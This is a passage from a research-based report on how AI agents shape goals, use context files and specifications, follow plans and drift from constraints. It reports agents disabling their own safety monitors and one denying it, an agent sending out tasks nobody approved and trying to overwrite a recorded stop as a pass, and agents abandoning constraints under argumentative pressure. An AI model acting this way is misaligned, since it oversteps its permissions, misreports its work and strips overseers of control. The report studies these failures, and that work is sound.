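The AI's goals in that experiment were easy to recognise, but in ordinary work they tend to emerge one detail at a time. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) traced this in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, using 638 logs of people working with AI chatbots on programming, data analysis, writing and planning. They used language models to break each goal down into requirements, such as a rest stop after lunch for a day out in Manhattan. The models then identified who had introduced each requirement and what had prompted it. Manual checks found this analysis over 90% accurate.

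People did most of the work of shaping the goals, and AI did 11% to 26%, depending on the type of task. AI contributed a larger share of the details, with chatbots introducing 33% to 47% of the individual requirements in writing, planning and data analysis. They also influenced people indirectly, most often by producing a draft that made the user think of something else to ask for.

The charity's manager might ask for a mailing to "all active supporters". An agent could decide that anyone who last gave more than five years ago isn't active and leave them out, so the agent would be choosing who gets a letter even though the manager set the goal.

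Making an agent explain itself before it acts can lead it to set more of the requirements. Kim and colleagues ran simulations in which AI models played both the user and the assistant. When the assistant had to send a message before using any tool, the share of requirements that came from the assistant rose from 24.5% to 42.9%. That share also rose sharply when the simulated user gave vague instructions. In one case, the user only suggested two topics for a literature review, and the assistant decided that the review must be a single narrative without subheadings. The correlation between the number of requirements a session produced and the quality of the work was almost exactly zero.

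An agent that talks more about its aims may therefore have more influence on the user's aims. That could still be better than silence, because the agent may apply its five-year rule without mentioning it, and the manager can only object to a rule that someone has stated.

There is much less evidence that people overlook this influence than that it exists. Ten people planned trips with an AI and then looked at an analysis of their own conversations. Nine said they noticed something new, and one said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". Their ratings of how much of the work they had carried out themselves fell by 1.8 points on a 5-point scale. Their ratings of who had shaped the goals hardly changed on average, with people giving themselves 0.2 points more credit and the AI 0.4 points less. Individual ratings of the AI's part in the goals changed by an average of 1.6 points, some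 up and some down. This suggests that people were unsure who had decided what, rather than consistently underrating the AI. The scores they saw on the screen may also have influenced their ratings.

Marking which goals the AI inferred and which ones a person endorsed would at least record where each goal came from, but it wouldn't settle who is responsible. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues that a record of who contributed what can't determine whether a contribution was legitimate or who should answer for any harm. Kim and colleagues saw the same difficulty when they gave two teaching assistants an analysis of how students had used AI on an assignment. The teaching assistants broadly agreed about what one student had done, but one gave the work 0 and the other left the mark at 100.

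## Do instruction files and written specifications help over a long project?

An agent may start each task in a long project knowing nothing about the last one. After the charity moves its donor records, it may use the agent to maintain the new database for years, and its staff won't want to explain the notes field each time. Teams can avoid this by keeping written records from one task to the next. Software teams mostly use context files, which hold standing instructions, and specifications, which state what each part of the software must do. Context files have not clearly improved agents' success at coding tasks. People who write specifications often find them useful, but there is little evidence that they lead to better software.

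### What a context file contains

A context file is a plain text file in a project's code folder. Coding tools find it by a set name, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code or AGENTS.md for Codex, and load it before the agent starts work.

Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, collected 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 public projects. The median length ranged from about 340 words for Codex to 535 for GitHub Copilot. Of the 332 files they read closely, 76% explained how to run tests, 71% covered coding style and similar details, and 68% described how the parts of the software fit together. Only about 15% covered security, and about 15% performance. Developers evidently use these files more to help the agent do its job than to set limits on it. The charity might likewise explain how to run an import but forget to mention the donors who don't want email.

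The files also tend to grow. Developers later changed about 60% to 67% of them, depending on the tool. In a sample of 100 such changes, 66 added instructions and at most 19 removed any.

### Do agents succeed more often with a context file?

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four coding agents on two sets of tasks. The first was SWE-bench Lite, a standard set of 300 problems from 11 popular Python projects, none of which had a context file. The researchers built the second set, CTXBench, from 138 bug fixes and new features in 12 less popular projects whose developers had written context files. An agent succeeded at a task if its code passed a set of tests.

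Each agent tried every task once without a context file and once with a file its own model had written using the tool's command for generating one. On CTXBench, it also tried each task with the developers' file. This table shows the percentage of CTXBench tasks each agent completed.

| Model behind the agent | No file | Model's own file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
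| GPT-5.2 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 |
| Average | 59.6 | 57.8 | 62.0 |

The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 points on average, and the models' files lowered it by about 2 points. Neither result was significantly different from having no file, but the developers' files did significantly better than the models' files. On SWE-bench Lite, the models' files made almost no difference to the success rate. The models' files raised the cost of a task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and by 23% on CTXBench. The developers' files raised it by nearly 20% on CTXBench.

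*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested whether the way agents receive information affects how often they succeed. The agents got no context file, the full text with its instructions, or a hint that they could look things up in a set of pages sorted by topic. Claude Code did 15 tasks from three Python projects and Codex did 17, with three attempts at each task under each condition. Claude Code succeeded in 53% of attempts without context and 56% with either form of it. Codex succeeded in 59% without context, 57% with the full text and 53% with the pages.

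None of these differences was significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit. Khatri estimates that it had a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point improvement. The pages also contained far more text than the context file in two of the three projects, so the comparison didn't isolate the effect of how the agent got the information. Gloaguen and colleagues' larger experiment is better evidence. It makes a large general benefit unlikely, but files written by developers may still give a small one.

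The studies disagree more about efficiency. Khatri cites work by Lulla and colleagues in which agents with context files finished sooner and wrote less. Gloaguen and colleagues found that costs rose for both Claude and Codex. Khatri suggests that the results may differ because researchers tested different agents, but mistakenly says Gloaguen and colleagues tested only Claude. What the files ask agents to do may explain more of the difference.

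### How an agent can follow a file and do no better

The agents in Gloaguen and colleagues' experiment generally followed the files. For example, they used uv, a Python package manager, an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more of the code. But using the team's preferred program doesn't make a bug fix more correct if another program would have worked, and extra tests help only if they reveal a mistake that the agent can fix. When the researchers removed the testing instructions from the files written by GPT-5.2, its costs on CTXBench fell by about a fifth and its success rate didn't change significantly.

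Much of the other content was redundant. Eight of the 12 files written by developers included an overview of the code, but context files didn't help agents reach the relevant part any sooner. Agents could already find their way around using the code and its documentation. When the researchers deleted the rest of the documentation, the files written by models raised success by 2.7% on average. A context file may therefore help more in a project that has no other documentation.

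Khatri looked at the tasks that agents had nearly completed and concluded that the agents lacked skill, not knowledge of the project. In one, the software had to renew a login before it expired, but the agent wrote code that renewed it only after a request had failed. The project's context file contained general advice, so it couldn't have prevented this. But the agent may have had the skill and not known which behaviour people wanted. One sentence in a specification for that task would have told it.

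One of Khatri's three projects had a useful instruction in its context file, a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set 3.7 times per attempt without the file and 2.4 times with it, and the average attempt fell from 45 minutes to 34. This result comes from five tasks, Khatri noticed it only after the main analysis, and Codex showed no such reduction. Still, the warning plausibly caused the reduction, because an agent without it can learn that a test is slow only by running it. A line about the charity's notes field would be useful for a similar reason, since an agent without it would probably learn about the field only after a donor complained.

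### What a benchmark of single repairs leaves out

In both experiments, each attempt began with a fresh copy of the project and ended with a set of tests, and nobody had to work on the result afterwards. A team may have written its context file so that ten developers don't have to correct the same naming mistake, or so that code from five agents looks alike to the person who reviews it. A success rate doesn't measure these benefits, or some of the drawbacks, such as the time people spend maintaining the file.

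The tasks in CTXBench were also unusually clear because an AI had rewritten each one as a detailed description of the problem and the expected behaviour. This made the scoring fairer, but a context file could add less to these descriptions than to a hurried message from a colleague.

A success rate also doesn't show whether the agent did something it shouldn't have. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites a pilot by Qu and colleagues in which a coding agent went beyond its task in 17.1% of runs. It never did so when the prompt also stated what it was allowed to do and what was out of scope. A file that made the charity's imports no faster or more accurate could still be well worth having for its rule about marked donors.

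### How spec-driven development works

A context file applies to every task, so it can't describe each one in detail. In *spec-driven development*, people and agents also write a specification for each substantial piece of work, and the agent builds from that instead of from a chat. Suppose the charity wants donors to be able to choose how often they hear from it. The work has four stages:

1. **Specification.** This states what the software must do and how to tell whether it does. For example, a donor who chooses "once a year" must get no more than one mailing in any 12 months. The agent usually writes a draft from what people tell it, and they correct the draft.
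2. **Technical plan.** The agent proposes how to build this, perhaps by adding a field to each donor's record and changing the program that selects donors for a mailing.
3. **Task list.** The agent divides the plan into small jobs, such as adding the field, and states how to check each one.
4. **Code.** The agent does the jobs and runs the tests.

A person is supposed to review the result of each stage before the next one begins. If the charity realises at the first stage that it must still send receipts to people who choose "once a year", it only has to change one sentence.

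The companies that make coding agents recommend similar methods. Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point* teaches engineers to give Claude an approved specification, let it interview them, and correct its plan before it writes code. Otherwise, according to the course, the plan stays in one engineer's head, where nobody else can review it. OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* calls for a plan that a complete beginner could follow with only the code and the plan file. Such plans and specifications are usually plain text. The programmer Armin Ronacher (2025) looked at how Claude Code works and found that its plans had no structure beyond the text itself.

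The idea of specifying software before building it is at least fifty years old, but many teams didn't do it because specifications took too much work to write. An agent can now draft a specification in minutes.

### How people use specifications

In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied how people use written specifications outside tool makers' demonstrations. They interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built spec-driven development tools, analysed 99 relevant Reddit posts and comments, and collected 470,795 specification files from 73,030 public code repositories. Because that collection includes homework and abandoned experiments, their findings about repositories come from 266 active and popular ones. Two tools, OpenSpec and Spec Kit, account for 89% of the files in that sample.

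Most practitioners used specifications selectively, skipping them for small jobs and bug fixes. One said there was no time for them in an emergency. The researchers estimate that 82% of the specifications in their sample described new features.

Most of the interviewees who hadn't built a tool read only parts of a specification or had another agent review it. In the repositories, 98.3% of specification files had a single recorded author, and bots had written 68.5% of the comments on particular lines. People may have discussed the files elsewhere, but the public record contains little evidence of the careful human review that the method relies on.

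### How specifications go out of date

Most participants reported that the code and the specification came to differ, which can happen in two ways. The agent may depart from the specification, for example by building software that allows one mailing per calendar year when the specification allows one in any 12 months. Or the specification may *decay*, for example if the charity later decides to allow two mailings and changes only the software.

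More detailed specifications probably go out of date sooner. Agarwal and colleagues found that 78% of specifications described how to build something as well as what it should do. Of these, 75% named particular functions, files, software versions or similar items, which may change when someone tidies the code, even if the software behaves the same. The guidance for both OpenSpec and Spec Kit is to leave such detail out, but practitioners included it because they thought the agent needed it for difficult work.

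The researchers inferred this from the files' contents and did not measure decay. They found only one recorded change in 81.5% of the files, but this is weak evidence of neglect because the count misses edits made before a file was moved, and many of the files describe finished changes and so don't need updating.

People mainly checked a specification against the code when they completed a change. OpenSpec, for instance, has a command that compares new code with the specification for that change. The study did not establish whether any of the tools check later that the code still matches the specification. Practitioners who wanted later checks built their own, and one reported that a checking command worked about half the time.

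Suppose in March the charity's agent changes how the database merges records, to stop couples getting two letters. The new code passes its tests, and couples get one letter. Nobody compares the code with last year's specification for opt-outs, which relies on each person having a separate record. A later check might find the conflict, but someone would still have to decide whether the code or the specification was wrong.

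An outdated record can be worse than none, because agents may follow it. Abdo and Brom cite an experiment by Xu and Wu with 320 runs of Claude Code and Codex. Without a corrective instruction, the agents followed an outdated instruction file over the existing code in 90.1% of their choices.

Old specifications also pile up. In the OpenSpec repositories that Agarwal and colleagues studied, records of past changes outnumbered current specifications by about three to one. O'Reilly's *The right amount of spec for agentic development* argues that more text isn't always safer, because models become less reliable as they read more. Gloaguen and colleagues found no link between the length of a context file and success, but the developers' longest file had only about 2,000 words. An agent that searches a year's worth of old specifications may have to read much more than that, including some text that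 will be wrong.

### Who benefits from a specification?

Most practitioners told Agarwal and colleagues that agents worked more reliably with specifications, but they couldn't tell how much of this came from better models. One team on Reddit compared using specifications with direct prompting. Using specifications took two to three times as many tokens and about twice as long, and the team concluded, "We couldn't prove it improved the code."

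Agarwal and colleagues suggest that individuals may benefit from working out what they want before they hand over the job. Several people found that reading the agent's draft showed them what they had not yet decided. If this is the main benefit, a conversation in which the agent asks good questions might help as much, as Kumar and colleagues' plan mode experiment also suggested. Nobody would then have to maintain a file. To test where the benefit comes from, Agarwal and colleagues propose having some people write a specification but withhold it from the agent.

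Benefits to teams were less common and came mostly from the few organisations where specifications passed between developers and people in other jobs. One interviewee's product owner had said, "Now I see what my developers are doing." Developer-only teams noticed less difference, and people who tried to introduce the method to their team on their own often met resistance. Agarwal and colleagues give an explanation close to Grudin's, that whoever writes the specification does the extra work and other people benefit later. The product owner had an immediate reason to read the specification, which developers lacked if they could read the code.

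These reports come from people interested enough in specifications to volunteer for an interview about them, and the researchers did not measure the quality of anyone's software. The study is more convincing on the difficulties, because even some enthusiasts described them.

### What happened in a workflow with approval at every stage

Abdo and Brom examined the logs of a much stricter method they had designed for Claude Code. It has six stages: a decision, a specification, a plan, a task list, the work itself and archiving. An AI reviewer checks each document against a fixed list of defects, and the user must then approve it before the next stage begins. The main agent gives each task to a separate agent, with a list of the files it may change. After each group of tasks, the main agent compares the project folder with its state at the start of that round of work. It is supposed to stop if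 anything outside those lists has changed.

The two researchers used this method for nine pieces of work in seven projects, including scientific software, technical books and their own paper. The logs are good evidence that written records can keep a long job going. One book revision took eight rounds over fifteen days. In three projects, a session ran out of room for the conversation, and the agent used the ticked tasks and the log to carry on. In another case, the agent proposed saving eight lessons, the user approved three, and the documents for the next piece of work referred to them. The records were not always right, however, and one log still described work as under way when nothing was running.

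On first review, the AI reviewer also reported a defect serious enough to block progress in 15 of the 20 documents for which its reports survive. Common defects included technical claims without evidence and checks that nobody could run as written. Nobody established how many of these defects were real, or how many others the reviewer missed.

By the end of the study, five of the nine pieces of work were complete, and the agents had done 288 of the 581 planned tasks. The main agent recorded unexpected changes in 11 of 247 checks. Six came from a program that synchronised files with the cloud, and only one came from an agent carrying out a task. The main agent stopped the work because of the check in four of the 11 cases. In another, it recorded a stop, then tried seconds later to change the entry to a pass but edited the wrong line.

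An agent could also act without clear approval. During one book revision, the main agent asked whether to replace some figures and took an ambiguous reply as consent. It added four tasks to a list the user had already approved. The AI reviewer objected that nobody had approved the new tasks, but the main agent edited the tasks and sent them out within two minutes. The user later had the change reversed.

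The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the method produced better work than a chat would have. Abdo and Brom, who designed the method, were its only users, and Claude Code analysed logs that Claude Code had written. The failures they report are still fairly credible, since designers have little reason to invent flaws in their own method. These failures show that an approval stage written as an instruction depends on the agent to follow it, and the agent may find reasons not to.

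### Are better models making written plans unnecessary?

Early in 2026 the software developer Ayman Nadeem launched Nuanced, a coding app built around planning. Users talked through an idea with the AI, answered its questions and approved a lasting specification before the AI wrote any code. By September, in *Plan mode is dead*, Nadeem (2026) had concluded that this was a mistake. Plans had served both to give the agent precise instructions and to help people understand what they were building. Nadeem argues that better models are making the first purpose obsolete, and that the second matters more than ever but a plan written before the work begins serves it poorly.

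The experiments on context files give the first claim some support. The developers' files raised the success rate of the weakest model, Qwen3-30B-Coder, by 8 points, while GPT-5.2 gained 3 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 3. Each agent tried each task only once and the standard errors were about 4 points, so these results are only suggestive. Stronger models may benefit less because they can work out more of what the files contain.

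But a better model doesn't necessarily have more information about the people it works for. Practitioners told Agarwal and colleagues that they wrote down internal systems, rules of their field and team conventions because the agent couldn't infer them. A future agent might search the charity's notes field without being told to, but it will have no record of the phone call in which a staff member promised a donor that the charity would never write again. People will probably no longer need to write instructions that make up for poor skills, but they will still need to record facts and decisions.

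Nadeem also leaves out a third purpose, letting an agent resume interrupted work. Abdo and Brom's projects relied on written records for this, and OpenAI's guide is written for an agent that remembers no earlier plans. Better memory in the tools may eventually serve the same purpose, but the charity's staff would still need to be able to read that memory to correct it.

On the second claim, Nadeem's experience matches what others have reported. Early users of Nuanced did not much want its long, AI-written specifications, and Nadeem found them painful to read. The team then added a guided tour of the specification, which put even more text on the screen. Some of the people Agarwal and colleagues interviewed also found long AI-written specifications hard to read. Nadeem also objects that the app made people finish thinking before they could build anything, although building often changes what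 they want. The interviewees likewise refined their specifications as they built, and some made a prototype first when they had only a vague idea.

Still, one app's failure is weak evidence against written plans in general. Nadeem blames Nuanced's design as well as improvements in models, and a shorter document or a less rigid process might have worked better. Anthropic's course recommends nearly the opposite approach. Anthropic sells the tool the course teaches, but its argument that colleagues can't review a plan in somebody's head holds no matter how good the model is.

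None of these studies tested whether people with a specification understand their software better than people without one. The charity could test this with new staff by giving half of them last year's specification and letting the other half question the agent about the code. It could then ask everyone whether a donor who opted out by phone would get the spring mailing, and check their answers against the actual mailing list.

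## Do AI agents keep to the plans and constraints they are given?

Agents that worked with context files generally used the tools those files named. Plans with many steps, and limits that get in the way of the job, are harder to follow. In experiments, agents have often skipped or reordered steps, and some have broken written limits when other text contained arguments against those limits. Newer models stick to a goal much better than older ones did, though they can still stray from it.

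### Advice and enforcement

An agent usually receives its plan as text in its instructions. Before each action, the model reads that text along with everything else in the conversation, such as error messages and file contents. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) call such a plan "advisory and without enforcement", because nothing checks the agent's actions against it. They suspect the plan influences the agent less as the conversation gets longer.

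Software can enforce a limit instead. If the charity gives its agent read-only access to the old database, the database will reject any attempt to change a record, whatever the agent has read or forgotten. The charity could also keep the mailing system's password from the agent until a member of staff has approved the trial import, so that the agent can't log in early even if it overlooks an instruction to wait.

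Enforcement also has gaps. A mail server that rejects every message to a marked donor would still let through messages to donors whose refusals are recorded only in the notes field. Read-only access protects the old records but doesn't ensure that the agent copies them correctly.

A limit also stops being enforced if the agent can change the software that enforces it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that, in October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened internal safety monitoring while doing other tasks, and that one of them then denied it. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that one agent, told not to send messages on the workplace chat app, switched off security alerts while fixing a testing system. Another agent removed its monitor while copying code from a different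 project. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation and had not determined whether the agents had followed their instructions overzealously or tended to evade monitoring.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) notes that agents that work for longer have more chances to behave this way. OpenAI had paused internal use of a long-running model after seeing failures that its earlier tests had missed, and it added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access.

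### How to score plan compliance

Liu and colleagues measured how closely agents follow a plan for fixing bugs in real software. The standard plan has four phases:

1. **Navigation:** find and read the relevant code.
2. **Reproduction:** write a test that fails because of the bug.
3. **Patch:** edit the code to fix the bug.
4. **Validation:** run that test again, and write new ones, to check the fix.

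A program assigned each of the agent's actions to a phase, and two of the researchers agreed with it almost perfectly on a sample of 320 actions. The researchers then calculated three scores for each run:

- **Plan phase compliance (PPC)** is the share of the plan's phases that the agent carried out at least once.
- **Plan order compliance (POC)** looks at when each phase first occurred. It is the largest number of phases that came in the right order, divided by the number of phases in the plan.
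- **Plan phase fidelity (PPF)** falls when the agent does things outside the plan. It is the number of phases in the plan, divided by that number plus the number of other kinds of activity. An agent with a four-phase plan and one extra activity scores 4/5, or 0.8.

The overall score for plan compliance is the geometric mean of the three:

**PC = (PPC · POC · PPF)^(1/3)**

A score of 1 means perfect compliance. Because the formula multiplies the three scores, a high score on one can't fully make up for a low score on another.

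In one run, the agent started by writing a test to reproduce the bug and didn't navigate the code until step 5. It first patched the code at step 8 and validated the patch at step 10. It covered all four phases, so its PPC was 1. Reproduction, patch and validation came in the right order but navigation came too late, so its POC was 0.75. If it did nothing outside the plan, its overall score was (1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.91.

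In another run, the agent read some code, patched it and submitted the result. It skipped reproduction and validation, so its PPC and POC were both 2/4. Again assuming that it did nothing outside the plan, its overall score was (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63. Neither agent fixed its bug.

A score of 0.63 seems high for an agent that skipped half the plan and never tested its work. The formula also gives every phase the same weight. If the charity's agent carries out four of the five steps in its plan in order, but skips the one that takes marked donors off the mailing list, every marked donor gets an email. Its PPC and POC are still both 4/5, so it scores 0.86. The scores are useful for comparing agents over many runs, but they don't show whether a particular departure from the plan did any harm.

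### What happened when the plan changed

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small with the same agent software. Each model worked on 497 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real bugs, and 31 from the harder SWE-bench Pro. With eight versions of the plan and some repeats, this came to 21,120 runs.

The table shows how each change to the standard plan affected three of the models on SWE-bench Verified. It leaves out DeepSeek-R1, which did very badly under several of the altered plans, but often because it kept producing malformed commands, which reveals little about planning.

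| Change to the standard plan | What happened |
|---|---|
| No plan | Fewer bugs fixed, though only slightly fewer by GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small |
| Reproduction removed | Fewer bugs fixed by all three |
| Validation removed | Far fewer fixed by GPT-5 mini, slightly fewer by DeepSeek-V3 |
| Existing tests added at the start and end | Little change for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, fewer fixed by DeepSeek-V3 |
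| Summary of changes added at the end | Little change in how the agents worked |
| Patch moved before reproduction | Moderately fewer fixed by GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, no real change for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Reminder of the plan every five steps | More bugs fixed by all three |

The standard plan helped all four models, although they didn't all follow it closely. Devstral-small nearly always went through the four phases in order, but also did things outside the plan. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan but often skipped phases. DeepSeek-R1 complied least, yet its success rate fell sharply without the plan, so even a plan that an agent follows loosely may keep its work focused.

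Agents did worse overall with a plan that was missing a phase than with no plan. Without a plan, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small mostly followed a routine they had learned in training, which resembled the standard plan. They reproduced bugs more consistently with no plan than with a plan that left out only reproduction, so the incomplete plan seems to have suppressed a useful step they would otherwise have taken. The charity should be careful with short lists, since an agent that would have checked the trial import unprompted might not do so if the list goes straight from export to import.

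Reminders are an easy improvement, but it isn't obvious why they work. They raised every model's success rate, but only DeepSeek-V3's compliance score improved, while the other models' scores stayed about the same. Liu and colleagues think reminders stop agents from straying into irrelevant work, such as looking through unrelated folders. The compliance score would not reflect that benefit, because looking through an unrelated folder still counts as navigation.

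Runs that fixed the bug tended to have higher compliance, and this relationship was significant for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1. But low compliance may partly result from failing to fix the bug, since an agent that gets stuck on a patch may never reach validation.

On SWE-bench Pro, compliance was 13% lower on average. The agents spent most of their effort on repeated navigation and patching, and many never reached validation. The SWE-bench Pro result is based on only 31 problems. Harder problems don't always reduce compliance; within SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 mini followed the plan more closely on hard problems than on easy ones. All four models are well behind today's best, so the exact size of these effects may not be the same for stronger models.

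### Plans that agents write for themselves

In a plan mode, the agent writes the plan itself. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents follow such plans, using three more recent models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. The agents used websites, fixed software bugs and did simulated household tasks. Each agent wrote a plan and kept the plan in its prompt while it worked. A program then checked whether the agent had carried out the steps in order, allowing for extra actions in between.

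Agents mostly did not preserve their plans. On three of the four sets of tasks, they preserved them in 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model and the task. On the fourth set, which used websites, they preserved them in 42% to 68% of runs. Agents preserved longer plans less often. On household tasks, they preserved 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of those with more than seven.

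These percentages are uncertain because the checking program's judgments agreed only weakly with those of two people who judged 100 of the runs. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the program scored 0.31 with one person and 0.34 with the other. The two people's agreement with each other was only slightly higher, at 0.35, so it may often be unclear whether an agent has followed a plan written in ordinary language. The charity could reduce this problem by writing steps that leave evidence, such as "save a list of the donors you removed".

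Oota and colleagues also tried four systems that run the plan in software instead of leaving it in the prompt. Each system plans differently. The table shows the percentage of tasks that DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed.

| How the agent worked | Household tasks | Software bugs |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | 44 | 38 |
| Its own plan in the prompt | 48 | 36 |
| Software ran a fixed plan | 56 | 37 |
| Software revised the plan after each step | 63 | 40 |
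| Software split the task among several workers | 84 | 44 |
| Software tried several plans and kept the best result | 92 | 40 |

Oota and colleagues emphasise the improvements from 48% to 92% and from 36% to 44% and conclude that the largest gains come from how a plan is executed. But the system that reached 92% had several attempts at each task, which would help almost any agent. When software ran a fixed plan, success rose by 8 points on household tasks and 1 point on bugs. Most of the improvement seems to have come from revising the plan, dividing up the work or trying again, rather than from following the original steps.

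Putting this model's own plan in the prompt didn't help it fix bugs, whereas the standard plan helped all the models that Liu and colleagues tested. One possible reason is that the standard plan reflects long experience of fixing bugs, while the model had to make up its own from the task description.

When another model rated the plans for household tasks, its ratings also had almost no correlation with whether the agent completed the task. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the quality of a plan separately from the agent's adherence to it, because an agent can follow a plan strictly without doing what the user asked.

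### Goal drift

An agent can change its steps and still pursue the right goal. Goal drift is more serious because the agent gradually starts pursuing a different goal. According to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), drift is hard to catch because it emerges from actions that each seem plausible. For example, the charity's agent might start by correcting import errors, then try to reduce the number of errors, and end up deleting any record that causes one.

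Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift in an agent managing a simulated investment fund. The agent was given a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It then received news and emails that favoured a competing goal, such as profit, but no instruction to switch.

The drift score measures how much less closely the agent's investments follow its goal under this pressure. An agent that puts 80% of its available money into low-emission companies when nobody argues against the goal, and 60% when people do, scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The highest possible score is 1, and an agent that sticks to its goal more closely under pressure scores 0.

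An agent can also drift through inaction. For example, it might stop buying polluting companies but keep those it already owns. In tests where the agent had to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions, drift through inaction was generally greater than drift through action. Checking only an agent's new actions could therefore miss much of the drift.

All four models in the study drifted to some extent. When they were instructed simply to maximise profit, their scores under pressure ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Drift fell significantly when they were also told that this was their "one and only goal" and that they should ignore emissions, but this helped less when the agents had to switch goals. Arike and colleagues found some evidence that agents were copying the pattern of their own earlier actions. Most agents drifted much less when the researchers replaced the earlier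 trading with meaningless text of the same length.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, March 2026) repeated the test with newer models, which showed almost no drift over 30 rounds of the same kind of pressure. But several of them did drift when they took over after 30 rounds from GPT-4o mini, an older model that had drifted. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted this. Others often recognised the right goal but failed to undo the earlier investments.

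This matters whenever one agent continues another's work. If the charity's first agent has been deleting awkward records, a replacement that reads the whole history may treat the deletions as normal. It would probably be safer to give the new agent the written goal, the limits and a list of finished steps, though Menon and colleagues didn't test this.

Some apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5 mini kept to its goal imperfectly until the instructions made clear that the budget included stocks the fund already owned. After that, it kept to the goal consistently.

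Agents can similarly stop following constraints in context files. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, put a constraint in an AGENTS.md file and gave agents 12 coding requests in a row. In some runs, the code included comments with arguments against the constraint. For example, one constraint was to save time by relying on an earlier login check, and the comments gave reasons to check again. GPT-5 mini followed the constraint at first, but by the ninth request it was breaking it in every run.

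The agents mostly followed the file when it required security, even when the comments contained arguments for speed or convenience. They were more likely to break a constraint that conflicted with values such as security and privacy, which their training had probably reinforced. The charity's rule about marked donors fits those values, so agents should be more likely to follow it. But they might still break it, since another model, Grok Code Fast 1, often stopped anonymising people's records when the code comments included complaints about lost accuracy.

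The codebases were small and the constraints somewhat artificial, but the results are still a good reason not to rely on a single check at the start. An agent that leaves marked donors off the first mailing could still include them in the ninth, especially if it keeps finding notes about lost donations.

### Constraints in a team of agents

A constraint can also fail because every agent leaves it to the others. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked teams of nine agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One agent managed the project and eight wrote parts of the program.

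The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both, because catching 95% of the cases in the test meant treating at least 27 of the 100 patients at $4,000 each, which alone averages $1,080 across all 100. So the agents had to decide which goal to favour.

The plain team missed more cases than a single agent did. The researchers tried several remedies. In one, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements before dividing up the work. In another, the manager made one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and let it change any part. The table shows the estimated gains across five Claude models.

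| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with the plain team (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 13 (not significant) |
| Safety document | 15 |
| One agent working alone | 24 |
| Safety lead | 26 |
| Safety document and safety lead | 32 |

The document alone reduced the number of missed cases only modestly, and its effect varied between models. It didn't make the agents more likely to test the finished program or notice that it was missing patients. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the document made them more cautious in their own parts of the work. The safety lead helped mainly by getting someone to test the whole program, notice the harm and try to fix it. These three behaviours explained 76% of the safety lead's benefit, but only 6% of the document's.

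If the charity splits its migration among several agents, each could follow the shared file in its own part while none checks the final mailing list. The file should therefore name who must check that list.

More capable models didn't reliably have a smaller gap between teams and single agents. Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on the sepsis task, at 59 points, but the smallest on a task that involved recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, at 3 points.

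However, a program with a higher safety score isn't necessarily better. A program that treated every patient would catch every case but cost $4,000 per patient. The experiment shows that a document and a safety lead can move a team towards the safety goal, but the charity would still have to decide how much it can afford to spend on caution.

### When an agent should depart from its plan

Some departures from the plan are improvements. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing easy bugs, where the report probably contained enough information to find the fault. Liu and colleagues also found between 4 and 16 bugs for each model that agents consistently fixed only without a plan. Agents given the plan wrote faulty tests and then kept trying to make the code pass them, while those without it skipped the test and fixed the bug, though they may have seen the answer in training. Liu and colleagues recommend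 treating compliance with the plan as a warning signal rather than something to maximise.

Measures of drift have a similar problem, because they count every departure from the instructions as a failure. In one of Saebo and colleagues' tests, the context file contained an instruction to write passwords directly into the code, and there was an objection in a comment signed by a security reviewer. Many employers would want the agent to follow the reviewer's advice. Menon and colleagues ran an emergency-room simulation in which the agent had to put insured patients first, even though critically ill patients could die waiting. An agent that moved the sickest patients to the front of the queue got a worse score.

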